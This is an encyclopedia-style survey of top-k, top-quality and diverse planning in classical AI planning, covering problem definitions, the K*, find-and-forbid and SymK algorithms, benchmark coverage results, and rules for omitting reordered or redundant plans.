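# Top-k, top-quality and diverse planning: giving a person a set of good-enough plans

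## Planning tasks, and three ways to ask for more than one plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading from a known situation to a goal. A planning program, or planner, might take a map of a delivery network and a list of parcels and return a schedule of loads, drives and unloads that delivers every parcel. Most planners return one plan, but some return many so that a person or another program can choose among them. A top-k planner returns the k lowest-cost plans, where the user chooses k. A top-quality planner returns every plan whose cost is at or below a limit the user sets. A diverse planner returns plans that differ from each other, sometimes with a limit on cost as well.

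### Tasks, plans and costs

Work on plan sets mostly uses classical planning tasks, in which the initial state is fully known, every action has exactly one outcome, and only actions in the plan change the state. A task has a finite set of variables, each with a finite range of values, such as where a truck is or whether a package is on board. A state gives every variable a value, and one state is the initial state. The goal sets values for only some variables, so many states can satisfy it. Each action has a precondition (values that must hold before the action can happen), an effect (values that the action sets) and a non-negative cost.

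A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal, with each action possible in the state where it is applied. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. Under these definitions, two plans that differ only in the order of two actions count as different, even if nobody would care about the order. Anything the action costs leave out has no effect on the plan's cost.

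An optimal planner returns a plan that is guaranteed to have minimal cost, while a satisficing planner only has to return a plan that reaches the goal. Outside planning, to satisfice usually means to accept an option that meets some threshold of quality, but in planning the only threshold is reaching the goal. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes the convention that all plans that reach the goal rank equally, and above any plan that doesn't. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an overview of the 2004 planning competition, defines satisficing planners as those that guarantee nothing except a correct plan.

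Optimal planning is generally much harder than satisficing planning. Competitions before 2004 ranked both kinds of planner together, which the overview calls unfair because the optimal planners were solving a different problem. It cites proofs by Helmert that in most benchmark domains satisficing planning takes polynomial time while optimal planning is NP-complete, meaning roughly that the running time of every known method explodes as the tasks grow. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes the current scoring, which still treats the two separately. An optimal planner gets 1 for each task on which it finds an optimal plan and 0 otherwise, while a satisficing planner gets C\*/C, where C is the cost of its cheapest plan and C\* the cost of a reference plan. A plan that costs twice as much as the reference therefore earns half a point. Satisficing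 planners thus also compete on cost, but without proving that their plans are optimal.

### Asking by number, by cost, or by difference

Top-k planning generalises optimal planning, which is the case k = 1. Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning*, define it in a way that amounts to this. Given a planning task and a whole number k, find a set of plans P such that:

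1. for every plan in P, every strictly cheaper plan for the task is also in P;
2. P contains k plans or, if the task has fewer than k, all of them.

Because of the word "strictly", the set must include every plan that costs less than one already in it, but it can leave out plans of equal cost. If several plans tie for the last places, any selection of them is correct. Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel (2020) use the same condition in *Symbolic Top-k Planning*. They point out that work on finding the k lowest-cost plans for a planning task goes back only to 2014, while work on the k shortest paths through a graph goes back to 1957.

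Top-quality planning drops the count. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea (2020), in *Top-Quality Planning*, need one line for it. Given a task and a cost bound q, find

P = {π : π is a plan for the task and cost(π) ≤ q}.

A request for all plans costing at most q has exactly one right answer, which is a set of plans. The user does not learn the set's size until the planner has finished, and the set is empty if q is below the optimal cost. Users rarely know the optimal cost beforehand, so it helps to give q as a multiple of it. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues used multiples from 1 (optimal plans only) to 1.2 (plans costing up to 20% more than optimal).

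A small example in the 2018 paper, which Katz and colleagues built for another purpose, shows how the two requests differ. A variable must go from its initial value to a middle value, and then to its goal value. Each step can be made by an action of cost 1 or an action of cost 2. This is like a journey of two legs, each of which can be taken by bus for 1 or by taxi for 2. There are four plans: bus–bus costs 2, bus–taxi and taxi–bus cost 3 each, and taxi–taxi costs 4.

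| Request | Plan set |
|---|---|
| k = 2 | bus–bus, and either bus–taxi or taxi–bus |
| k = 3 | bus–bus, bus–taxi, taxi–bus |
| q = 2 | bus–bus |
| q = 3 | bus–bus, bus–taxi, taxi–bus |
| q = 4 | all four |

With k = 2, the planner returns the cheapest plan and only one of the two plans of cost 3. Nothing in the task favours either of those two, so the choice depends on which one the search reaches first. A traveller with a heavy suitcase on the first leg would welcome taxi–bus but might not see it. A cost bound never splits a tie, because plans of equal cost always fall on the same side of it, but the user gives up control over the number of plans. In this task a bound can yield no plans, one, three or four, but never two. The requests k = 3 and q = 3 return the same plans only because the tie ends at the third plan, and a user who does not yet know the costs cannot aim for that.

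Diverse planning also needs a measure of the distance between plans. Katz and Sohrabi (2020), in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, describe the usual method, which scores a set of plans by taking the average or the minimum of the distances between each pair. Authors differ on what the planner must then achieve. Some require k plans with every pair at least a given distance apart, some also cap the cost of each plan, and many planners guarantee neither and only try for variety. Katz and Sohrabi treat top-k and top-quality planning as the extreme cases in which only quality matters.

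The bus and taxi task shows that the extra demand can exclude the cheapest plan. If the bus on each leg counts as a separate action, two pairs of plans share no action: bus–bus with taxi–taxi, and bus–taxi with taxi–bus. With a cost limit of 3, only the second pair qualifies, and it doesn't include the cheapest plan. By contrast, a top-k set always includes an optimal plan if the task has any plan.

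All three requests normally assume a task in the form above, with every precondition and effect spelled out. Benke, Miller and colleagues (2023) relax this requirement in *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators*. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible courses of action by trying them in a simulator, then extract plans from the resulting tree in best-first order.

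### When most of the plans are the same plan

A plan is a sequence of actions, so a planner asked for more plans can return sequences that no person would call alternatives. Speck and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to carry a ball from room A to room B. It can move only while holding the ball, and it cannot come back. The sensible plan is to pick up the ball, move and drop it. If every action costs 1, a request for k = 3 returns that plan and two of cost 5. In one, the robot picks the ball up, drops it and picks it up again before moving. In the other, it drops the ball in room B, picks it up and drops it again. Larger values of k add plans with more of these loops, without limit. If the loops cost nothing, even a cost bound can admit infinitely many plans.

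Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, is unwilling to rule out all plans with loops. If the user's preferences are not fully known, or the task description is incomplete, someone might want a plan that passes through the same state twice. Probably nobody would want the robot's detours, but the general point holds because the task contains no information about which differences matter to a person.

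Reorderings cause more trouble than loops, and a logistics task from Katz and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how much trouble they cause. There are two cities, each with an airport and an outlying location. One truck works in the first city and two in the second, and an aeroplane flies between the airports. Two of the four packages must go from the first city's outlying location to its airport. The other two must go from the second city's outlying location to the first city's outlying location. Every action costs 1.

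An optimal plan takes 20 actions. A truck in the second city collects that city's two packages and drives them to the airport, and the aeroplane carries them to the first city. Meanwhile, the first city's truck brings its own two packages to the airport, swaps them for the two that have flown in, and drives those back out. The only real decision is which of the second city's two trucks to use, but the task has 6,602,112 optimal plans. Half are reorderings of the plan with one truck, and the other half are reorderings of the plan with the other truck. Changing which package goes onto the truck first, or whether the first city's truck loads before or after the aeroplane takes off, doesn't affect the goal or the cost. But each such choice makes a new sequence, and the number of sequences multiplies as the choices combine.

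With k = 1,000,000, every plan in the set for this task is optimal, and the set contains about 15% of the optimal plans. The definition allows all million to use the same truck, so the user could read the entire set without learning that there is a second one. The set has to include a plan that costs more than 20 only once k reaches 6,602,113. This task is not unusual. Katz and colleagues ran a top-k planner with k = 1,000,000 on 1,797 tasks from past planning competitions. It found a million plans for 211 of them, and for 210 of those, every plan was optimal.

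This is why they call the focus on the number of plans "somewhat artificial". In the applications they have in mind, nobody wants a million plans. People set k high in the hope that the planner will find something interesting before it stops, and then discard the reorderings. With a bound of q = 20, the planner treats the tied plans alike, but the bound by itself still gives all 6.6 million. To reduce these to the two plans that a dispatcher would recognise as different, the user also needs a rule for omitting plans that others can represent. Katz, Lee and Sohrabi (2024) call this rule a dominance relation in *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning*.

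Whether reorderings of a plan are clutter depends on the use, though. In one of Speck's examples, a rover carries a drone that must photograph two places, and the cost is the same whichever comes first. The user is choosing between these two orderings.

### Why want a set, and what "good enough" refers to

People usually want a set of plans because they suspect that the task leaves something out, often a preference. In 2009 Nguyen, Do and colleagues argued that a planner with only a partial model of what the user wants should present the Pareto set rather than look for a single optimum. The Pareto set contains the plans that no other plan improves on in one respect without being worse in another. They acknowledged that the full set is hard to compute and hard to show to anyone, so they looked for a small representative subset.

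Sometimes the evidence is unreliable. In plan recognition, which means working out what someone is doing from reports of their behaviour, each plan is a candidate explanation, and some of its actions discard reports as unreliable. The top-ranked explanation may be wrong, so an analyst wants the next-best ones as well. In other cases, the world doesn't match the task's description. Speck notes that a rover with several routes can switch to another without replanning if one turns out to be blocked.

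In all of these uses, whether a plan is good enough depends only on its cost in the planning task. People ask for a set of plans because the cost function leaves something out, but they still use that function to choose the set. In the logistics task, flying between cities and loading a box onto a truck each cost 1, so a plan that saves one flight by adding two loads counts as worse. If a driver has already worked a double shift, plans that use that driver's truck still rank as high as before.

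If the model omits only a small cost, a top-quality set can still be guaranteed to contain the plan that suits the person best. Suppose a plan's real cost to the person is its modelled cost plus an unrecorded penalty between 0 and some amount Δ. Let C\* be the optimal modelled cost. A plan with modelled cost C\* then has a real cost of at most C\* + Δ. The plan that suits the person best has a real cost no higher than that, and its modelled cost cannot exceed its real cost. A top-quality set with q = C\* + Δ therefore contains it. If avoiding the bus on the first leg is worth 1.5 to the traveller with the suitcase, q must be 3.5, and the resulting set includes taxi–bus. A top-k set gives the same guarantee only if k is large enough to include every plan within that bound.

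Someone still has to guess Δ. If the penalty can be large, for example because the low-cost route crosses land where the trucks aren't allowed to drive, the plan a person would want may cost far more than any bound that keeps the set small enough to read.

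## Finding the k cheapest plans

An ordinary optimal planner can't list the runners-up. Most optimal planners search outwards from the initial state and drop any new route to a state that they can already reach at the same cost or less. That is safe if the user wants one optimal plan, since one cheapest route to each state is enough, but the second-cheapest plan may use a dropped route. K\*, the oldest of the methods now in use, keeps a record of the dropped routes. Find-and-forbid planners solve the task again with the earlier plans ruled out, and the SymK planner keeps the routes in its search throughout.

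In the most general case, finding k plans belongs to the same complexity class as finding one. Speck and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has at least k plans up to a given length is PSPACE-complete, as was already known for a single plan. This makes it one of the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. But if plan length is limited to a polynomial in the size of the task, deciding whether one plan exists is NP-complete, while deciding whether k exist is PP-hard, which roughly means that it can require something close to counting the plans. They take this to suggest that top-k planning is much harder in practice than ordinary planning.

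### K\*: recording the detours

A planning task defines a graph in which the states are nodes and the actions are edges, so a plan is a path from the initial state to a goal state. Methods for finding the k shortest paths through a graph should therefore also find the k cheapest plans. Yen's algorithm, from 1971, starts with the cheapest path. For each node on that path, it finds the cheapest way to leave the path there and still reach the end, and the cheapest of these deviations becomes the next path. But in planning the graph is usually far too large to write out in full, so a planner has to generate it piece by piece during the search.

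Aljazzar and Leue designed K\*, published in 2011, for graphs of this kind. It starts with A\*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the route with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost of the route so far and h is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, the first complete route that A\* selects is optimal.

While A\* runs, K\* also stores the actions for which A\* has no further use. Lee, Katz and Sohrabi, in *On K∗ Search for Top-k Planning*, a paper from 2023, set out the bookkeeping. The cheapest known routes to all the states form a tree. Any other stored action, leading from a state u to a state v, is a detour with the added cost

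δ(u, v) = g(u) + cost of the action − g(v).

This is the extra cost of entering v by that action instead of by the cheapest route. A plan follows the tree between detours, so a list of its detours describes it completely. Its cost is the optimal cost plus the added costs of its detours.

In the bus and taxi task, the tree is the two bus rides, with g = 0 at the start, 1 at the halfway point and 2 at the end. A taxi on the first leg is a detour with δ = 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and a taxi on the second leg has δ = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The empty list of detours gives bus–bus at a cost of 2. Either detour alone gives a plan of cost 3, and both together give taxi–taxi at 4. Loops also come from detours. If the robot picks up the ball and drops it again before moving, the drop leads back to the initial state and is a detour with δ = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the plans with one loop cost 5 when the sensible plan costs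 3.

K\* goes through the lists in order of cost using an algorithm that Eppstein published in 1998. The algorithm treats every list of detours as a node in a second graph and starts from the empty list. From any list, it can replace the latest detour with a slightly higher-cost one or add another detour. Eppstein's data structures arrange these choices so that each list has at most four successors. Once the structures are built, each additional path takes, in theory, constant extra time.

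K\* can start listing plans before A\* has explored everything. It alternates between the two algorithms, and before reporting a plan, it uses the lowest g + h in A\*'s queue to check that no unexplored route could lead to a cheaper one. If one could, K\* goes back to A\* and enlarges the graph.

The original method works smoothly only with a consistent heuristic, one whose estimate never falls by more than the cost of the action taken. Then A\* has already found the cheapest route to a state by the time it expands that state, so the tree only grows and the added costs stay correct. With an inconsistent heuristic, A\* may later find a cheaper route to a state it has already expanded. This changes g for that state and possibly for many states beyond it, and every δ computed from the old values is wrong. Aljazzar and Leue suggested refreshing the records when this happens, but according to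 Lee and colleagues they gave too few details. K\* planners before 2023 accepted only consistent heuristics, which ruled out LM-cut, one of the most accurate heuristics in optimal planning.

Lee and colleagues' own planner can use LM-cut because it updates and re-sorts the records before each round of listing. K\* needs a graph with one end node, but many states can satisfy a planning goal. Planners therefore add a zero-cost final action that leads from any goal state to a single artificial one, which can make the heuristic less accurate. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues search the altered task but compute the heuristic on the original. They also replaced Eppstein's intricate data structures with simple linked lists, which lost his guarantee on running time but didn't slow the planner down on planning tasks.

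### Find and forbid: solving the task again

In 2018, Katz and colleagues proposed a loop that leaves the search to an existing optimal planner. The planner finds an optimal plan, a program rewrites the task to exclude exactly that sequence of actions, and the planner solves the new task. The loop continues until it has k plans or the rewritten task has no solution. It works with any optimal planner, whatever its heuristic, and finds the first plan as quickly as that planner would alone. Riabov, Sohrabi and Udrea had tried a similar method in 2014, but it created a new task for each action of the plan it had just found, so the number of calls to the planner grew quickly.

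The difficulty is to remove one sequence and keep all the others, including those that use the same actions. Katz and colleagues add a flag, which starts at "on the plan", and a set of yes/no variables that together act as a marker showing how much of the found plan the traveller has followed so far. The goal now also requires the flag to be at "off the plan". Then they replace the actions with copies that cost the same as the originals:

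| Copy | Made for | Extra precondition | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | each position in the found plan | flag on, marker at this position | marker moves one position forward |
| Leaving | each action in the found plan | flag on, marker at none of the action's positions | flag goes off |
| Free | each action in the found plan | flag off | none |
| Ordinary | each action not in the found plan | none | flag goes off |

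Suppose the planner has found bus–bus. A traveller who tries it again uses the following copy on both legs and arrives with the flag still on, so the goal isn't satisfied. With taxi–bus, the taxi switches the flag off and the bus ride uses the free copy. With bus–taxi, the traveller follows the found plan for one leg, and then the taxi switches the flag off. This task never needs a leaving copy, because each bus ride is possible only at its own position in the plan. The robot does need one if, for example, its found plan is to pick up the ball, move and drop it. Picking up the ball and dropping it at once then uses an action from that plan in the wrong place. Leaving copies also preserve longer plans that begin with the whole found plan and then continue.

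At most one copy of an action is possible in any state, so each sequence of actions in the old task matches exactly one in the new task, at the same cost. The loop is therefore sound. If some plan outside the set were cheaper than one inside it, that plan would still have been available when the planner returned the more expensive one, and an optimal planner would have returned the cheaper plan instead. The loop is complete because a rewritten task with no solution proves that no plans are left. In the bus and taxi example, the second and third rounds return the two plans of cost 3 in either order, the fourth returns the plan that takes a taxi, then another taxi, and the fifth proves that there are only four plans.

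Each round of this basic loop solves an optimal planning task from scratch, and the task grows each time by an amount proportional to the length of the last plan. Finding a thousand plans would take a thousand rounds. Katz and colleagues therefore derive further plans from each one the planner returns, and forbid them all at once.

One way to get more plans is to reorder the actions of a plan already found. For example, suppose a robot with two arms must carry four balls from room A to room B, two at a time. On each of the two trips, it can pick up the pair of balls in either order and drop them in either order, so swapping neighbouring actions turns one plan into 2⁴ = 16. A more thorough procedure goes through all valid orders of the plan's actions until it has enough plans, so it can also find plans that move the second pair of balls first.

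A planner can use symmetry to find plans with different actions. A structural symmetry swaps the names of variables, values and actions without changing the preconditions, effects, costs or goal. For example, it might swap two balls or the robot's arms. If the swap also leaves the initial state unchanged, applying it to a plan gives another plan of the same cost. The planner can therefore add all the symmetric versions to a set of the cheapest plans and still have a correct answer, for a larger k.

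Two plans that pass through the same state can be spliced by following one up to that state and the other from there on. Katz and colleagues use this by storing the plans as a graph of states and actions. If all the plans in the graph are optimal, every path through it to a goal is optimal too. This can fail when some of the plans aren't optimal, as their four-plan example shows. A graph made from bus–bus, bus–taxi and taxi–bus also contains taxi–taxi, which costs more than any of them. The planner has to hold such plans back until it has listed everything cheaper. In the four-ball task, symmetry and splicing turn a single plan into all 384 optimal ones. There are 24 ways of picking up the first pair, 2 of dropping it, 4 of picking up the second and 2 of dropping that.

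These shortcuts speed up the loop by producing plans that a dispatcher would consider the same. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, the version with full reordering and symmetries found 1,000 plans for each of 18 lift tasks, with an average of one call to the optimal planner per task. On the five planetary rover tasks where it succeeded, it needed an average of 84 calls.

### SymK: searching whole sets of states

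SymK, the planner Speck and colleagues introduced in 2020, handles many states in one step. It stores a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a yes/no function that is true for exactly the states in the set. Other diagrams represent the actions, and a single operation on both computes every state the actions can reach from the set. This kind of symbolic search was already a strong method for optimal planning. It often found several optimal plans at once, but planners returned only one.

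The search sorts states by the cost of reaching them. For the robot that must carry one ball to room B, let s0 be the initial state, s1 the state where it holds the ball in room A, s2 the state where it holds the ball in room B, and s3 the goal state. Each action costs 1.

| Cost | States reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | s0 |
| 1 | s1 |
| 2 | s0, s2 |
| 3 | s1, s3 |
| 4 | s0, s2 |
| 5 | s1, s3 |

Ordinary symbolic search would drop s0 at cost 2 because it has already seen s0, but SymK keeps it. At cost 3 the set contains the goal state, so SymK works backwards through the table to recover the sensible plan, choosing at each step a state from which an action leads to the current one at the right cost. If the user asked for three plans, the search continues to cost 5, where working backwards yields the two plans with a loop. The backward search never reaches a dead end, because the table records the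 exact cost of reaching every state. SymK stops when it has k plans, or when it has already expanded all the states still waiting and none of them lies on a path to the goal. It can also search from both ends and join the halves where they meet, which is usually faster.

If picking up and dropping the ball cost nothing, a search that keeps every state would go back and forth between s0 and s1 forever. SymK therefore does drop repeated states among those it can reach from one another for free, and puts the loops back in when it reconstructs the plans. The resulting set still satisfies the definition but may be useless. In one family of competition tasks, passengers can step into and out of a lift for free. Speck and colleagues asked for 10,000 plans for the first of these tasks. The shortest plan they got had 14 actions and the longest had 20,012, which is the length of the shortest plan with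 the same two free actions added 9,999 times. Both plans cost 42. They acknowledge that SymK will keep extending a free loop and leave out other plans of the same cost. In his later thesis, Speck notes that the search can be modified to return only plans without loops.

SymK needs no heuristic, so it can handle a wider range of tasks. Many heuristics don't support conditional effects, which make what an action does depend on the state, or axioms, which derive some facts from others. The developers' page for *SymK* lists support for both.

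### Which planner finds the most plans

Researchers compare top-k planners by coverage, the number of tasks for which a planner returns k cheapest plans or proves that fewer than k plans exist. The three main comparisons all used tasks from past planning competitions and allowed 30 minutes per task. The coverage figures below can be compared only within the same year, because the task collections differed and the memory limit rose from 2 to 4 to 8 GB.

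| Year and tasks | Planner | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, 1,667 tasks | Find and forbid | – | 841 | 574 | 423 |
| | K\* | – | – | – | 452 |
| 2020, 2,242 tasks | SymK | 1,293 | 1,282 | – | 1,232 |
| | Find and forbid | 1,280 | 1,020 | – | 503 |
| 2023, 1,827 tasks | K\* with symmetry | 1,036 | – | 1,022 | – |
| | K\* without symmetry | – | – | 933 | – |
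| | SymK | – | – | 892 | – |
| | Find and forbid | 1,056 | – | 652 | – |

In 2018 Katz and colleagues found that on competition tasks their find-and-forbid loop was ahead of K\* for every k up to 4,320, and K\* was ahead after that. K\* covered nearly the same number of tasks for every k. It either ran out of memory before finding any plans or found them all quickly, whereas find and forbid mostly ran out of time. The researchers also tried tasks from real applications, which had been written to be efficient for planners. On these, find and forbid typically got only one plan from each call, so it found few plans within the limits. K\* found 10,000 plans for every task except in risk management, where it did so for 133 of 200 tasks. So the result on competition tasks depended partly on how many variants of each plan those tasks allow.

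SymK changed the ranking of top-k planners in 2020. As k rose from 1 to 10,000, its coverage fell by less than 5%, while that of find and forbid fell by more than 60%. At k = 10,000, SymK also covered more than twice as many tasks as K\*. But Speck and colleagues ran K\* without a heuristic, because modern consistent heuristics didn't support the conditional effects in some of the tasks. They argued that this made little difference, because the iPDB heuristic had improved K\*'s coverage by less than 2% on the tasks without conditional effects.

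That result turned out to be specific to the program they tested. With the rebuilt K\* of 2023, iPDB raised coverage at k = 1,000 from 587 tasks to 862, and LM-cut raised it to 933. Katz and Lee report these figures in *K∗ Search over Orbit Space for Top-k Planning*, where they also add symmetry to the search itself. In their planner, one representative stands for all the states that differ only by a symmetry, such as those in which the robot holds a different ball in the same arm. Optimal planners had already used this technique to avoid exploring equivalent states. It is harmless when one plan is enough, but a top-k planner has to return the symmetric plans too. Katz and Lee prove that it still can, because paths through the graph of representatives match the plans of the original task one to one. Picking up ball 1 and picking up ball 2 lead to the same representative, but they remain separate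 edges. To recover a plan, the planner follows a path from the initial state and undoes the swaps of object names step by step.

Adding symmetry let K\* with LM-cut cover 89 more tasks, a much smaller gain than LM-cut had brought. The resulting planner covered 130 more tasks than SymK at k = 1,000, doing better in 32 groups of tasks and worse in 20. Find and forbid was still best for a single plan, but K\* with symmetry and LM-cut overtook it by k = 5. Katz and Lee attribute the remaining gap at k = 1 to partial-order reduction, which saves work by not exploring every order of actions that don't affect one another. Find and forbid can apply it inside each call to its optimal planner, because each call needs to return only one plan. In K\* it would remove plans that a top-k set may have to include. In *K∗ and Partial Order Reduction for Top-Quality Planning* (2023), Katz and Lee therefore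 use it for a different problem, in which the planner may leave out reorderings.

Each of the three comparisons came from the developers of the planner that won it. The results can still be right, and Katz and Lee's numbers agree with the earlier finding that SymK easily beats K\* without a heuristic. But the treatment of K\* in 2020 shows that results can depend heavily on which version of a rival's program is tested.

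More recent work has not settled the ranking. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, compared planners that list plans with a tool that counts them without listing them. The tool did well, especially on tasks with very many plans, but the test involved counting all plans up to a given length, not returning the k cheapest. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, describe SymK as the state-of-the-art top-k planner and use it to generate five plans for each goal. They did not compare planners themselves, and in the 2023 results K\* with symmetry was already ahead at k = 5. For such a short list, on a task that all three planners can handle, the choice of planner may matter less than whether the five plans differ from one another.

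## Finding every plan within a cost bound, without trivial variants

A request for every plan within a cost bound often produces far more plans than anyone could read. In 2025, Speck and colleagues counted the plans for competition tasks in which every action costs 1. For each task, they took the shortest plan length they could find and counted all plans up to that length, then up to multiples of it. The median task had more than 100 plans up to the shortest length found, and the highest count was above 10¹⁵. When they allowed plans up to 1.5 times that length, the median rose above a million and the maximum above 10²¹. These figures include only the tasks for which at least one of their four programs finished counting within 30 minutes.

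Many plans within the cost bound are the same to a person. In the logistics task, the only meaningful choice among 6,602,112 optimal plans was which of two trucks to use. Researchers have therefore defined smaller sets that count as complete because each omitted plan has a stand-in in the set. The definitions differ in what a stand-in must share with the plan it replaces, and a rule that suits one user can leave out the plan another user wanted.

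### Four rules for leaving plans out

Katz and colleagues introduced unordered top-quality planning in 2020, which ignores the order of actions. Two plans are equivalent if they contain the same actions, each the same number of times, and the set must contain at least one plan from every group of equivalent plans. With q = 20, two plans are enough for the logistics task, one using truck 2 in the second city and the other using truck 3.

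Raising q to 21 adds plans in which trucks 2 and 3 carry one package each, which takes one more drive than using a single truck. A dispatcher might want this option, for example if neither truck has much room. But the set must now also include a plan in which truck 2 carries both packages while truck 3 drives to the airport empty. This is not a reordering of truck 2's usual plan, because it has an extra action.

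Katz and Sohrabi (2022) remove such extras in *Who Needs These Operators Anyway*. Under their subset rule, a plan can be left out if another plan in the set uses only some of its actions. The plan with the empty drive is left out because truck 2's plan reaches the goal without that drive. The plan with one package on each truck stays because it doesn't contain all the actions of either single-truck plan. The rule as written covers only plans with extra actions, but their planner also leaves out reorderings.

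They also tried a stricter version that ignores how often an action occurs. Suppose the planner has found the plan a–b–a, and a–b–d also reaches the goal. The stricter version discards a–b–d because it contains both a and b, whereas counting repeats would keep it because it has only one a. The stricter version suits users who regard similar ways of reaching an intermediate goal as the same.

The subset rule also solves a problem with zero-cost actions that the unordered rule cannot. If picking up and dropping the ball cost nothing, the robot can repeat both any number of times without raising the plan's cost. The resulting plans aren't reorderings of each other, because each has a different number of pick-ups. Even with only one plan per group, the set is infinite, so the 2020 planner would never stop producing plans. Under the subset rule, the plan without the extra pick-ups and drops represents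 all the others.

Katz and Sohrabi prove that a smallest set under this rule is always finite. If a plan returns to a state it has already visited, removing the actions between the two visits leaves a shorter plan that can represent the longer one. The remaining plans never repeat a state, and a task with finitely many states has finitely many such plans.

A loopless rule excludes only plans that visit a state more than once. In *Loopless Top-K Planning*, von Tschammer, Mattmüller and Speck (2022) applied this rule to top-k planning by changing SymK to find the k lowest-cost loopless plans. They show that running an ordinary top-k planner and discarding the plans with loops can miss loopless plans if some loops have zero cost, because the planner may keep extending a loop, as SymK did in the lift task.

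The rules give different results for four plans in the logistics task with q = 22, assuming that truck 2's usual plan is already in the set:

| Plan | Unordered | Subset | Loopless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 2's plan, with its packages loaded in the other order | left out | left out | kept |
| Truck 2's plan, plus an empty drive by truck 3 | kept | left out | kept |
| Truck 2's plan, with a package loaded, unloaded and loaded again at the start | kept | left out | left out |
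| One package on each truck | kept | kept | kept |

The loopless rule keeps the empty drive because truck 3 never drives back, so no state repeats. If every action has a positive cost, an optimal plan has no loops or needless actions. With q = 20, the loopless rule would therefore keep all 6,602,112 plans.

For some users, some of the orders matter. Katz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Some Orders Are Important*, let the user mark a set of actions whose order the planner must respect. Two plans are equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times and if deleting all the unmarked actions leaves the same sequence. Suppose a rover has to warm up its camera and then take a photograph, and must also collect a soil sample at some point. It has three plans:

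- warm up, photograph, sample
- warm up, sample, photograph
- sample, warm up, photograph

Under the unordered rule, the planner has to return only one of these plans. If digging might spoil the photograph, the user can mark the photograph and the sample. The planner must then return the first plan and either of the others.

Katz and colleagues give several reasons for wanting this. A user may have preferences about order that the task doesn't record. The task may also lack a precondition or an effect, and then the one order the planner returns may not work. But people often know that certain orders don't matter, such as the order in which different trucks make their drives, and they can leave those actions unmarked.

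### Forbidding a collection of actions in any order

To find one plan from each group, the 2020 planner uses the find-and-forbid loop from top-k planning, but it forbids every ordering of the found plan's actions instead of a single sequence. The rewritten task has a counter for each action in the found plan, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the action occurs. As before, the goal requires a flag to be off, but the flag now switches off when a new plan uses an action that isn't in the found plan, or uses an action more often than the found plan does. Each counted action has one copy for each value of its counter.

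Suppose the planner has found truck 2's plan, which uses 20 different actions once each. Any reordering of it ends with all 20 counters at 1 and the flag still on, so it doesn't satisfy the goal. In truck 3's plan, the flag switches off as soon as truck 3 loads a package, because truck 2's plan doesn't contain that action.

Forbidding several plans takes more care. An earlier method, which Katz and Sohrabi designed for diverse planning, pooled the actions of all the plans found so far and forbade every plan that used only those actions. In the logistics task, the pool would contain the actions of both trucks, so the planner would never find the plan with one package on each truck. Missing a few such plans is acceptable in diverse planning, but not when the planner must find them all. The 2020 version therefore has a separate flag for each found plan, and the goal requires all the flags to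 be off. Driving truck 3 switches off the flag for truck 2's plan, and driving truck 2 switches off the flag for truck 3's plan, so the planner can still find the plan that uses both trucks.

The rewriting also forbids any plan that uses only some of a found plan's actions, because no counter goes over its limit. This is harmless if all actions have positive costs, because the smaller plan is cheaper and the planner has already found it. But if the planner first returns a plan with a needless zero-cost action, the rewriting then forbids the plan without that action, even though the planner hasn't found it yet. Katz and colleagues prove that the loop finds everything as long as the optimal planner always returns the shortest of the cheapest plans.

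For the logistics task with q = 20, the loop needs two calls to the optimal planner. The first call returns a plan that uses one of the trucks, and a symmetry that swaps the trucks gives the other plan. The second call returns a plan of cost 21, which shows that no other plans are within the bound.

The subset rule needs a different rewriting, because it also has to forbid plans that add actions to one already found. Katz and Sohrabi add a second phase that begins once a plan has reached the original goal. For each plan already found, the new plan must pass a zero-cost check that it uses some action fewer times than the found plan does. For example, if the found plans are a–b–a and c–a, the new plan a–b–d passes the first check because it uses a once instead of twice, and the second because it doesn't use c.

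### How often planners can finish

Katz and colleagues compared their unordered planner with the top-k planner they had set to find a million plans, using the same 1,797 competition tasks. Each planner had 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per task. A task counted as covered only if the planner proved that no other plan lay within the cost bound. The top-k planner stopped once its plans exceeded that bound.

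| Cost bound, as a multiple of the optimal cost | Tasks covered by the top-k planner | Tasks covered by the unordered planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 282 | 398 |
| 1.05 | 254 | 353 |
| 1.10 | 199 | 292 |
| 1.20 | 124 | 209 |

Coverage rose by 41% with the cost bound at the optimal cost and by 69% with the bound at 120% of optimal. The unordered planner had the easier problem, since only the top-k planner had to list every order, but a user who would discard the reorderings needs only the easier problem solved. At the optimal cost, the two sets of plans could be compared on 280 tasks. In 115 of these, the unordered planner returned a single plan where the top-k planner had to list several orders of it, in one case 60,480. In another 115, the two sets were the same size, so ignoring order did not shorten the list.

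Even the unordered planner finished only 22% of the tasks when the bound was the optimal cost, and 12% when it was 120% of that cost. Neither planner finished any task in 19 of the 64 groups. An interrupted run is still useful because the loop finds plans in order of cost. If the last plan it found costs 23, the set already represents every plan that costs less than 23.

In 2022, Katz and Sohrabi used the same tasks with 3.5 GB of memory and looked only for optimal plans. The unordered planner covered 337 tasks, the subset planner 361 and its stricter version 364. The unordered planner had covered 398 in 2020 with less memory, so something else must have changed, and only scores from the same year are comparable. The subset planner covered 16 of the tasks in which a two-armed robot carries balls, compared with 5 for the unordered planner. It also covered two lift tasks for which the unordered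 set is infinite. The unordered planner covered more tasks in a few other groups because its rewritten tasks are simpler.

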